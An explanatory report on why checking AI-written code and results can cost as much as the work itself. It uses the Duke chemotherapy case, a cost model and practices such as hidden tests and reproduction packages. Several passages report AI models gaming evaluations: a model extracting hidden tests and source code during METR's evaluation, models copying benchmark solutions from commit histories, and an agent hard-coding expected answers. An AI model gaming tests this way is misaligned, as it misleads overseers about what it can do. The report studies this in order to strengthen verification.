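# Checking AI-written code and results: why it can cost as much as the original work, and what reduces the cost

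## What a reviewer has to decide: trust the work or redo it

Checking AI-written code and results means finding out whether a program, or a number it produced, is right when an AI system did most of the work. Editors, auditors, senior engineers and co-authors have always had to decide whether to trust other people's work or check it. The check that takes the most effort is redoing all of the work. The choice between trusting and checking comes up more often now because AI systems write code and run analyses much faster than people can read them.

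Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) constructed the following example in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* to explain how they used an AI system to audit conference papers. A reviewer receives a table comparing two models, along with the script that made it. The table gives each model's root mean squared error, a standard measure of how far predictions fall from the truth (lower is better): 0.80 for Model A and 0.60 for Model B. The table's author states that the script reproduces these values to within 0.001. The reviewer runs the script, which finishes without errors and prints 0.64 and 0.36. These are the squares of 0.80 and 0.60, so the script apparently printed the mean squared error without taking the root.

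### The questions a check can answer

"Is this right?" turns out to be several questions:

- Does the code run?
- Does it give the reported numbers?
- Does it do what the author says it does?
- Is that the right method for the problem?
- Does the conclusion follow from the result?

In the example, the code runs but does not produce the reported numbers, because it does not compute what the author says it does. The claim that Model B is more accurate still holds, since B has the lower error with or without the square root. A reviewer cannot tell from running the script whether squared error was a sensible measure to use, given that one huge miss can dominate it.

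A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Dong and colleagues describe scripts that recreate a table by reading in numbers the authors saved earlier, without rerunning the experiments behind them. The table then matches perfectly, but the reviewer learns nothing about where the numbers came from. A program can also do exactly what its author says and still use a bad method, such as testing a predictor on the same data used to build it. Even a sound method may not support the conclusion. The two models in the example ran on synthetic inputs, which is weak evidence of how they would perform on real ones.

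The conference audit covered 133 tables and figures from 36 papers. Of the 48 checks that succeeded, three still left something for the authors to clarify or repair. Of the 85 that did not succeed, 68 gave no reason to ask the authors for anything. A run can fail to finish because the data are private or the full experiment takes too long. These are one venue's judgments under its own rules, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

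### Terms

An *agent* is an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps with little human input. For example, an agent told to compare two models writes a script, hits an error, fixes it, runs the script again and fills in the table. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines research agents as systems that select the next action themselves, rather than having a person select it. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which its author submits for review before anyone merges it. An example is a forty-line change to how a billing program rounds cents.

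A *specification* states what the code or analysis should do, such as "root mean squared error for both models, to within 0.001". An *oracle* is any independent way to tell whether an output is correct. For a program that factors large numbers, multiplying the factors back together is a quick oracle. A *log* is the record of what an agent did, including commands, outputs, edits and discarded attempts. A reviewer could learn from a log, for example, that the agent tried twelve versions of a regression and reported one.

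This report distinguishes three kinds of check. To *rerun* a result is to run the author's code on the author's data and compare the output with the report, as the reviewer did above. To *redo* it is to answer the same question from the same data with new code, which here means ignoring the script and computing the two errors from the raw predictions. To *replicate* it is to test the same claim on new data, for example by trying both models on next year's records. The literature uses such terms less consistently. The biostatistician Gary Rosner, whom Goldberg (2010) interviewed for the trade newsletter *The Cancer Letter*, used "reproducibility" for getting the same results from the same code and data, and called a method "generalizable" if it predicts well on a different data set.

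### What made it reasonable to trust people

Most reviewers of human work redo very little of it. Science relies on what Baggerly (2026), in *Rigor and Reproducibility*, calls a "large scale presumption of regularity", and reviewers have had decent grounds for it. Authors have reputations, and a long run of sound results is evidence that the next one will be sound. They are also accountable for their work and stand to lose something if it is wrong. Tidy, documented code used to take hours to write, so it was a sign that somebody had spent hours working closely on the problem. And a reviewer who finds three samples missing can ask the author why.

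Visible effort probably loses the most value as evidence when an agent did the work, because an agent produces tidy, documented code in minutes whether or not the analysis is sound. Asking the submitter to explain a choice loses nearly as much value if they have not read the work. They can pass the question to the agent, but then the reviewer has one more output to check. Reputation is also weaker evidence, because the submitter earned it on work done by hand, and the agent's own record is an average over many tasks that may not resemble this one. Accountability holds up better, since a named person can still answer for the result, but someone who never read the code could not have caught the error, however much they stand to lose.

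An agent can supply a complete log of its work, which human analysts rarely do, because every command it issues passes through software that can record it, including discarded attempts. But reviewers may not get that log. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems, most of them built on language models, and found that 83% came with released code but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

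### The Duke chemotherapy predictions

A well-documented case of outsiders checking an analysis predates AI agents by more than a decade. In November 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a method for predicting, in a few steps, which chemotherapy drug would work for which patient. They started from a standard panel of tumour cell lines with public drug-response data and picked the lines most sensitive and most resistant to a drug. They then found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups and used those genes to classify patients. Doctors elsewhere wanted to use the method. According to a 2011 *New York Times* account, reprinted in the Star-Advertiser, the lung cancer researcher John Minna first asked two statisticians at M.D. Anderson Cancer Center, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to check the work, and several other doctors asked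 them too.

Baggerly and Coombes had the public data and some of the Duke software, but no usable account of which cell lines, genes and rules had produced the published figures. They had to infer the methods from the raw data and the reported results, an exercise they call "forensic bioinformatics". *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) sets out the reconstruction drug by drug.

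For doxorubicin, the Duke team had posted a table with 144 unnamed sample columns and 8,958 unnamed gene rows. Baggerly and Coombes worked out by experiment how the numbers had been transformed (take logs, centre and scale each gene, undo the logs, round to two decimals). They put the public data through the same steps and compared rows by brute force until all 8,958 matched. This identified the 22 cell lines behind the predictor and showed that the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were swapped. The sensitive group included a cell line whose name stands for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin. With the labels swapped, an accurate test would lead doctors to give the drug to patients it does not help. The test set had 122 patient samples, but only 84 were distinct, and one appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. A replacement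 file in 2008 had 95 rows but only 80 distinct samples, six of them with both labels.

The published gene list for cisplatin separated sensitive from resistant cell lines only after every entry was shifted by one row. To find which of 30 candidate lines the authors had used, the statisticians started from a guess, changed the status of one line at a time and kept whichever change brought the most genes into agreement. This raised the number of matches from 30 to 41 out of 45, and the authors' software then produced a chart of gene activity identical to the published one, even though the published gene list was wrong. The authors had singled out the four entries that never matched as biologically interesting, among them the DNA-repair genes ERCC1 and ERCC4. Two of the four came from probes that were not on the chip, so the data could not have produced them.

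The papers also did not state how they combined predictions for several drugs, and they used a different rule for each of three combinations. Baggerly and Coombes found the rule for a four-drug regimen (paclitaxel, fluorouracil, adriamycin, cyclophosphamide) in formulas embedded in a spreadsheet. It added the four drugs' separate probabilities of working, p₁ to p₄, and subtracted the product of all four. For two independent drugs, the sum minus the product is the chance that at least one works, but for four the correct expression is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄). With every probability at 0.5, the correct answer is about 0.94, while the Duke rule gives 1.94, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. The rule did yield values above 1 throughout, and someone had rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

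In the study meant to validate the combinations, the laboratory had processed all samples from one treatment group on one scanner and all samples from the other group on another, on different dates, so even correct code could not have separated the effect of the treatment from the effect of the scanner. The published accuracy score for the study's best single predictor was 0.943, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the statisticians' closest approximation scored 0.348. When they repeated the whole approach without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

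They call such reconstructions "time-consuming" in their paper but give no figure. Goldberg reports that they estimated about 1,500 hours, or roughly nine months of full-time work for one person. That total covers the Duke group's work generally, not a single paper. There is no count of the Duke team's hours to compare it with, so it does not show that the check took longer than the original work.

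Asking the Duke authors for explanations worked for a while. Baggerly (2011), in *Forensic Bioinformatics*, says he sent his first email on 8 November 2006 and received the first data from Potti eight days later. By May 2007 the Duke authors wanted to "bring this to a close", and in February 2008 Potti declined any further exchange. In print they defended using both the training data and the test data to build the predictor. *What have we learned from the Anil Potti training and test data* (2014) quotes their summary that "they reproduce our result when they use our method." Even if that were true, it would show only that the method gives the reported numbers. The critics objected to the method itself, because the predictions were poor once they kept the two sets of data apart.

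Meanwhile Duke was running three clinical trials that used the tests to choose patients' drugs. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), the cisplatin test was used in a lung cancer trial although its developers had reported validating it only on ovarian cancer cell lines and tumours. Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and hired two outside statisticians, who found the approach "viable and likely to succeed", and the trials resumed. A deep review would likely have taken four to six weeks of intensive work, and the Institute of Medicine doubted that anyone had encouraged the statisticians to attempt one. Duke's leaders also withheld a new report by Baggerly from the statisticians, for fear of biasing them. The report covered the 59 samples used to validate the cisplatin test, of which 43 had the wrong sample labels and the other 16 had the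 wrong gene labels.

The trials finally stopped because *The Cancer Letter* revealed in July 2010 that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. "It took that to make people sit up and take notice," the biostatistician Steven Goodman told the *Times*. Until then, people had trusted the work on reputation despite three years of documented errors.

William Barry, a Duke statistician, went back to the original source data for the cisplatin test only afterwards. He found that the drug-response measurements Duke had given the National Cancer Institute did not match it. The test's predictions were significantly associated with drug response in the supplied data, but the association disappeared when the true measurements were used. Both the institute and Duke's outside reviewers had worked from data the investigators supplied, and rerunning or redoing an analysis cannot detect corruption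 in the data it starts from. Duke ended the three trials, which had enrolled 117 patients by Baggerly's count and 127 by the sum of the Institute of Medicine's figures. Grens's *Oncologist Found Guilty of Misconduct* reported that in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had fabricated information in six grant applications and nine papers, all since retracted.

Baggerly himself calls the case "pathological", and fraud on this scale is a poor model of ordinary work. But honest analysts also accidentally swap labels and shift lists by one row, and Baggerly and Coombes had seen both mistakes before in other groups' data. They also cite a survey of 18 quantitative papers in *Nature Genetics*, a journal that required authors to deposit their raw data. The researchers who ran it reproduced the results of two papers and judged ten impossible to reproduce even in principle.

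## Why a check can cost as much as the work

Some answers are much quicker to check than to find. To factor 8,051 by hand, a person can try dividing it by each prime in turn until the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Checking that answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. The gap grows with the size of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. The check works no matter where the factors came from, so if the source is unreliable, the reviewer loses little more than the time it takes to reject wrong guesses.

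Checking a matrix product takes more ingenuity. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a claimed product without redoing it. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and an agent reports that their product is C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The reviewer picks a random list r of zeros and ones, say (1, 1), and compares A(Br) with Cr:

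- Br = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)
- A(Br) = (1×11 + 2×15, 3×11 + 4×15) = (41, 93)
- Cr = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94)

The results differ, so C is wrong (its last entry should be 50). Using the list (0, 1) would also have revealed the error, but using (1, 0) or (0, 0) would not, because they multiply the column with the wrong entry by zero.

At least half of all possible lists expose any wrong product. To see why, take a wrong entry in column j and pair up the lists that differ only in position j. Switching that position from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero for both lists in a pair. Each fresh random list therefore at least halves the chance of passing a wrong product, and after 20 lists that chance is below one in a million. A trial takes about 3n² multiplications. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, 20 trials take 60 million, against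 a billion for the schoolbook method. (For 2 × 2 matrices there is no saving.)

In both examples, a short calculation shows whether the answer is right, and the reviewer doesn't need to know how anyone arrived at it. But the calculation checks only that one answer. Multiplying 83 by 97 shows that a program factored 8,051 correctly, but the program could still factor the next number incorrectly.

### What most code and analyses lack

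Most programs and data analyses come with no such calculation, so the reviewer has to follow the author's reasoning. Suppose an agent analyzing a shop's sales writes a line that drops every row with a negative amount. The line is right if negative amounts are typing errors and wrong if they are refunds, and the reviewer can't tell which from the code. The reviewer has to find out how the shop records refunds, look at the dropped rows and check whether a later step subtracts refunds separately. Someone doing the analysis by hand would probably have learned all this before writing the line.

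Programmers report the same problem with larger pieces of work. Three Dots' *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, a blog post from August 2026, describes a feature that looked simple and ended up as 50,000 lines of agent-written code. People who receive code from an agent have to rebuild the context they would have had from writing it by hand, which the post calls much harder than reviewing the same amount of human-written code. The author still doubts that writing the feature by hand would have been faster, even counting the hours spent fixing the agent's version. This is one practitioner's experience, and the post gives no timings.

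*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If an analysis took eight hours to write and twelve people each spend two hours working out what it does, they spend 24 hours in total, three times as long as the writing took.

Omissions are harder to find than wrong lines because there is nothing on the page to look at. If a file contains duplicated samples, like the Duke test set, a script that analyses it can be correct in every line and still give misleading results because it lacks a line to remove the duplicates. A reviewer can notice the omission only by working out what the script should contain, which is a large part of doing the analysis. People who write code by hand find many of these cases along the way, for example when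 a total comes out too high and they look for the reason. Three Dots makes a similar point about edge cases, the unusual inputs that a programmer discovers while writing.

Running the code can replace much of the reading, but only if the reviewer can recognise a right answer. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call the difficulty of recognising one the oracle problem. Researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but had given much less attention to working out the correct output. In most industrial testing, a person has to judge each output.

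The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described this difficulty in a 1982 paper on what she called non-testable programs. People write some of these programs to find an answer they don't know, and others print more output than anyone could examine. Data analysis is usually the first kind. A reviewer who has to confirm that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4.2 points can't look up the correct figure and compare.

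Partial oracles help reviewers catch some mistakes without knowing the right values. One kind, which testers call a metamorphic relation, uses a known relationship between outputs. For example, doubling every prediction error should double the root mean squared error. The conference-audit script left out the square root, so its output would have quadrupled, and a reviewer could have caught the mistake. The same test would not catch a script that skipped every tenth record, because its output would still double.

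Another kind looks for obvious faults, such as a crash or a probability above 1. Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. A crash detector is nearly complete because correct programs rarely crash, but it is far from sound because programs usually produce wrong numbers without crashing. Obvious faults can also disappear before a reviewer sees them. At Duke, someone rescaled the impossible probabilities, which hid the fault.

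Rare errors take the most effort to find. Suppose a billing program gives wrong totals on Sundays, and a tester tries dates at random. If an error affects a fraction f of all dates, n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Twenty tests therefore have a 95% chance of finding the Sunday error, which affects one day in seven. If the program is wrong only on 29 February, one day in 1,461, the same chance requires 4,376 tests. Without an automatic way to tell whether a total is right, somebody must also work out the correct total for each test. At one minute per total, that takes 20 minutes for the Sunday error and 73 hours for the leap-day error. A tester can try 29 February directly, but only if they think of leap days.

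*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds this pattern into a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to AI. The model assumes that each extra unit of checking effort adds less to the chance of detecting an error than the one before, and costs more. Early checking finds the obvious errors, and deeper checking needs independent recomputation, outside sources or an expert. One formula the paper uses for the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is effort and α is the worker's skill at checking. Under this formula, if the first unit of effort catches half of all errors, the second catches a further quarter and the third an eighth. These are theoretical assumptions, though they fit the leap-day arithmetic.

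### The dispute over whether checking is easier

AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether checking work is generally easier than producing it. The answer matters a lot to them because some hope to have AI systems do safety research and people check the results.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they couldn't play in, buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and companies can judge their employees' work in far less time than the work took. Leike also estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet review committees agree on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions, and on accepting 94% of the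 papers rated highly enough for a talk or spotlight.

That is a lot of agreement for about 1% of the effort, but it is weaker evidence about whthe papers are correct. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Reviewers also rarely rerun a paper's code, so they can agree on the paper and both miss the same bug. Leike limits the claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

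He also cites the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe. NP is roughly the class of problems, such as factoring and Sudoku-style puzzles, for which a short piece of evidence lets anyone confirm a yes answer quickly. If the conjecture is true, some of those problems have no quick method of solution. But NP includes only problems with a quick check, so the conjecture can't show how many everyday tasks can be checked quickly.

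The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a more limited claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He says only that *some* tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
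- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Wei also describes tasks that take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. He includes some data-processing programs, because following someone else's code takes as long as writing one's own. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but testing whether it benefits people in general would take years.

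One of his examples of easy checking seems harder to check than he suggests. He says a layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly, although building it takes a team of engineers years. A layperson can see whether photos load, but not whether strangers can read private messages or whether the site will fail when a million people log in at once.

If Wei's law holds, the average error in AI-written code may also get harder to spot over time. Developers can train a model against errors that an automatic test detects, so those should become rarer first. A larger share of the remaining errors would then be ones that nobody can test for quickly. This is an inference from the law, not something Wei measured.

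John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks the optimists are badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, who he believes sees verification as generally easy. Wentworth expects that close research into almost any object in his house, such as the refrigerator, desk or keyboard, would reveal a flaw that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. He expects people who delegate research to AI to have the same trouble spotting flaws.

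An example in the comments under his post is closer to a code reviewer's position. A contractor delivers a large piece of C code, and the customer wants to know that it does what they asked for and has no security holes. Software can prove that code meets a formal specification, but writing that specification may take at least as much work as writing the code. Another commenter adds that authors can keep to techniques they understand, while reviewers have to deal with whatever the author chose.

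The household examples show that checking is hard, but not that it is harder than producing. A buyer who can't find the flaws in a refrigerator would have even more trouble building a better one. Unlike Wentworth, one commenter who looked into popular products reports mostly finding clever features they had not known about. Wentworth calls his view "very testable" but costly to test, and he offers no measurements.

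The refrigerator reply is weaker when the reviewer is a programmer who could have written the code in a day. That person could realistically redo the work, and Leike concedes that this may sometimes take less effort than checking it. If people suspect that code hides something harmful, they can't safely run it to see what happens, and he writes that rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He cites Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

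A reviewer can also refuse to accept code they can't follow and ask for a simpler version. This is probably the best practical answer to the C example, since the author then has to help make the code checkable. It doesn't help with code that looks clear but is wrong. A commenter on Wentworth's post thinks such cases are rare with a good reviewer, but gives no evidence. When clear code is wrong, the reason is often that something was left out.

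In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike suggests shifting some of the effort to a second model, which points out possible bugs for a person to confirm. Confirming a bug is much easier than finding it. This works well for showing that code is wrong, but a reviewer who has confirmed and fixed ten bugs still doesn't know whether there is an eleventh. To rule that out, the reviewer would have to know that the code works for every possible input, which no single line can show.

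Much of the disagreement seems to come from different ideas of what a check should establish. Leike's examples are mostly about telling good work from bad, or finding one flaw that is enough to reject something, which often takes little effort. Wentworth wants to know that no important flaw remains. For ordinary code and analyses without an oracle, establishing that can plausibly take as much effort as the original work, and both Leike's concession about untrusted code and Wei's remark about data processing suggest the same. Which check a reviewer needs depends on how much harm an undetected error would do.

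### A cost model

A simple model makes that dependence explicit. It measures everything in hours:

- H is the time to do the work by hand.
- P is the time to instruct the agent.
- V is the time to check the agent's output.
- q is the chance that the output is right.
- m is the missed-defect rate, the share of wrong outputs that the check passes as sound.
- e is the chance that work done by hand is wrong.
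- L is the loss from an error that slips through.

Doing the work by hand takes H hours and leaves a chance e of losing L, so its expected cost is:

H + eL

Delegating the work always costs P + V. With probability 1 − q the output is wrong. The check then either catches the error, and someone redoes the work by hand at a cost of H + eL, or misses it, at a cost of L. The expected cost is:

P + V + (1 − q)[(1 − m)(H + eL) + mL]

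The model assumes that the check never raises a false flag (a warning about correct work), that people redo all rejected work by hand, that nobody checks hand work, and that every error costs the same. In practice, false flags raise the cost of delegation, and fixing the agent's version instead of starting again lowers it.

The table uses invented numbers. The job takes eight hours by hand (H = 8) or half an hour to delegate (P = 0.5). The agent is right 80% of the time (q = 0.8), and a person working by hand is wrong 5% of the time (e = 0.05). The last three columns give the expected cost in hours for three sizes of loss.

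| Option | Missed-defect rate | L = 5 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do it by hand | n/a | 8.3 | 13.0 | 58.0 |
| Delegate, no check | 100% | 1.5 | 20.5 | 200.5 |
| Delegate, 1-hour check | 60% | 2.8 | 14.5 | 126.1 |
| Delegate, 4-hour check | 30% | 6.0 | 12.3 | 72.6 |
| Delegate, 8-hour check | 5% | 10.1 | 12.0 | 29.5 |

When a missed error loses 100 hours, a quick check is worse than doing the work by hand. The instructions take half an hour and the check takes one hour, but missed errors add an expected 12 hours (0.2 × 0.6 × 100). Even if fixing a detected error took one hour instead of eight, the total would fall only from 14.5 to 14.0 hours, still above the 13.0 for hand work. The option with the lowest total in this column is to spend eight hours checking a job that takes eight hours to do, which saves only one hour over doing it by hand. The difference between the four-hour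 and eight-hour checks is too small to matter, given that the inputs are invented.

If the loss from an error is five hours, the total comes to 2.8 hours with the one-hour check, 8.3 by hand, and 1.5 with no check. Catching an error isn't worthwhile here, because redoing the job takes more time than the error would waste. This might be true of a throwaway chart for an internal meeting. Of the four ways of delegating, not checking has the lowest total for losses below about 22 hours, the one-hour check from there to about 61, the four-hour check to about 93, and the eight-hour check above that. The code and the agent are the same throughout, so how much checking is worthwhile depends heavily on what people will use the result for.

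If a missed defect would lose 1,000 hours, thoroughly checked hand work has a lower expected total than thoroughly checked agent work, at 21.3 hours against 29.5. This assumes that a colleague gives the hand work the same eight-hour check, with the same missed-defect rate and the same rule about redoing rejected work. Without a check, the expected total for hand work rises to 58.0 hours. When errors cause very large losses, starting from more reliable work saves more time than delegation does.

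The cost also depends heavily on the agent's reliability, q. At L = 100, raising q from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the cost of the one-hour check from 14.5 to 4.8 hours and makes it the lowest-cost option. Lowering q to 0.5 makes hand work the lowest-cost option, since even the eight-hour check then has a cost of 17.2 hours. Reviewers seldom know q for a given task, and m is even harder to estimate because nobody noticed the errors that the check missed.

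The person who decides how much to check may also bear only part of the loss. Suppose an undetected error takes up 100 hours of an employer's time, but the programmer is responsible for only five of them. Based on the table, the programmer's fastest option is to delegate and not check, which takes 1.5 hours. That choice takes 20.5 hours for the employer, compared with 13.0 if the programmer had done the work by hand.

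Huang and colleagues model this conflict with almost the same cost structure. They find that workers who are poor at checking can rationally delegate too much and leave their institution worse off than before it had AI, even without laziness or misplaced trust. In the basic model, a worker's best choice is to delegate either everything or nothing, except in exact ties. A small change in the worker's or the AI's skill can therefore cause a jump from careful manual work to unchecked delegation. The result is theoretical, but it gives managers reason not to assume that checking will decline gradually enough for them to notice.

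Organisations could track these costs with the "Verification Tax", a ratio from *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026). It divides the cost of automated tests, review, security analysis and rework by the cost of generating the code. If P stands for the cost of generation in the example, the ratio is about 3.3 for the one-hour check and 19 for the eight-hour check, including the expected time for redoing rejected work. The ratio rises whenever generation gets cheaper, even if checking is no harder than before. Bhati warns against simply minimising it, since a team can lower it by skipping tests or approving changes without reading them. In the example with a loss of 100 hours, the eight-hour check has the lower total cost despite its higher ratio.

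## Making the work checkable before it starts

Baggerly and Coombes had to recover facts that the Duke authors had once known, such as which cell lines they had used and how they had combined the drug scores. A reviewer can avoid much of this effort if the person who commissions an agent's work asks for the right records before the agent starts. In the cost model, this increases P, the time to instruct the agent, and reduces V, the time to check. It usually saves time overall because the agent can do most of the record-keeping itself.

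### Write the specification first

A specification written in advance saves the reviewer from having to work out afterwards what the code should do. It helps most with omissions. For the shop's sales figures, it might read:

- Keep refunds in the data and subtract them from sales.
- Remove duplicate orders, matching on order number, and report how many there were.
- Report total sales for each month. The total for the year must agree with the accounts to within £50.

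The reviewer can now look for the line that removes duplicates, and will notice if it's missing. The £50 limit is an acceptance criterion, a condition that the result either meets or fails. It's best to set such limits before anyone sees the result, because afterwards it is tempting to widen them until it passes.

If a result depends on random numbers, the error limit has to allow for variation between runs. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had an agent reconstruct each of four papers three times. One paper presents a method for recovering an equation's coefficients from data. For one coefficient, the three attempts were off by 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. All three met the researchers' 10% limit, but one would have failed a 1% limit.

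Plain sentences are enough for most specifications, and take much less work than formal ones.

### Keep some tests away from the agent

An agent that can see every test can write code that passes them all without solving the problem. In the extreme case, the program stores the expected answers and looks them up. A few tests the agent hasn't seen would expose this in seconds; without them, a reviewer would have to read the code to notice. The reviewer should write these tests from the specification before seeing the code, since tests written afterwards can easily repeat the code's assumptions.

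The agent must also be unable to access the hidden tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. The model's intermediate submissions sometimes included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

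METR (2026) wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating it detected:

| Scoring of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
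| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Checking only whether the tests passed would have given the highest figure, which is about 24 times the lowest. Even the lowest could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

A reviewer can reduce this risk by running the hidden tests on a separate machine and keeping the solution out of the agent's copy of the project. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes).

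### Check the tests too

Tests can also reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark, contains 500 tasks based on real bug reports from open-source Python projects. It grades a model's solution with the tests that accompanied the project's own fix, and the model does not see these tests. Three experts screened each task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark). The benchmark's true share of faulty tasks may be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

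In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A programmer who fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails the tests. In another, the project's original change fixed three problems. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and engineers reviewing separately found 249. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. Insufficient checking was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the tasks, and the agent-assisted review gave that label to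 4.1%.

The best models pass 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% are broken, the models must be passing some of the broken ones, and those make up at least a tenth of all the tasks. Weak tests could explain some of those passes. A model may also guess an unstated requirement or remember it from training. On one SWE-bench Verified task, GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it recalled a parameter from the project's release notes, although the task description did not explicitly ask for that parameter.

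OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models fail because of bad tests, but its finding about weak tests goes against that interest. Both audits suggest that even tests written by experienced programmers need to be checked against the specification. The reviewer can look for the sentence in the specification that requires what each test checks. A test with no such sentence may be too strict. The reviewer can also check that, for every sentence in the specification, at least one test would fail if the code ignored it. If not, the tests are too weak.

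### Ask for small changes in a fixed environment

The change that fixed three problems at once also shows why a pull request should do one thing. The reviewer can compare a single-purpose change with one part of the specification, and can reject it without holding up anything else. Suppose an agent makes ten unrelated changes, each with a 90% chance of being right. If it submits them together, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the reviewer should send the bundle back about two times in three, and will have to reread at least part of it each time. If the agent submits them separately, on average nine of the ten can go through the first time. This assumes that the changes don't affect one another. If they do, someone also has to test them together.

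The author should also record the random seeds and the exact versions of the operating system, programming language and libraries. Otherwise a reviewer who gets a different answer may spend hours investigating a difference that has nothing to do with the work. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail depending on the Python version, or on whether they ran on Linux or Windows. Many programmers avoid this problem by using a container, a file that bundles a program with the software it needs. If a reviewer runs the work in the same container and still gets a different answer, the cause is more likely to be a real error.

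### Make a package that someone else can run

A reproduction package brings these records together so that a stranger can rerun the result. A good one contains:

- the raw data, or instructions for getting them
- the code, with one command that regenerates every reported number
- the software environment and random seeds
- the expected output, running time and hardware
- a list that links each reported number to the file and line that produced it
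- the full log, including failed and discarded attempts
- a list of anything that others can't rerun, with reasons

The single command saves the reviewer from working out which scripts to run and in what order. It should start from the raw data, not from saved results. It should also delete old output first, so that a number left over from an earlier version can't end up in the final table. If the full analysis takes days, the author can add a faster command that starts from saved intermediate files, as long as it is clearly labeled as doing so.

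A reviewer can also use the log to see where the agent had trouble. In one of Hans and Bilionis's reconstructions, the agent recorded 71 executions and later replaced 11 of them, while two other attempts at the same paper took 12 executions each, with none replaced. A reviewer with limited time could start with the 11 replacements, since the agent got something wrong there at least once.

A list of what others can't rerun prevents wasted attempts. If the papers in Dong and colleagues' conference audit had listed private data and very long computations at the start, the auditors could probably have skipped some of the failed checks. The list can also show what others can still check. One of the papers that Hans and Bilionis used describes a simulation of fluid flow past a cylinder but does not include the simulated data. The agent could confirm the form of the equations, but not the exact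 coefficients.

Economics journals already ask for much of this. The American Economic Association requires authors to provide their data and code, and its data editor checks the package before final acceptance. The README template its journals recommend has a table where authors list the program and line number that produce each table and figure. If the data are confidential, authors have to explain how other researchers can apply for access. Authors can also use cascad, a French certification service that reruns their code on their data and certifies how closely the output matches the paper.

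### Tie each claim to its evidence

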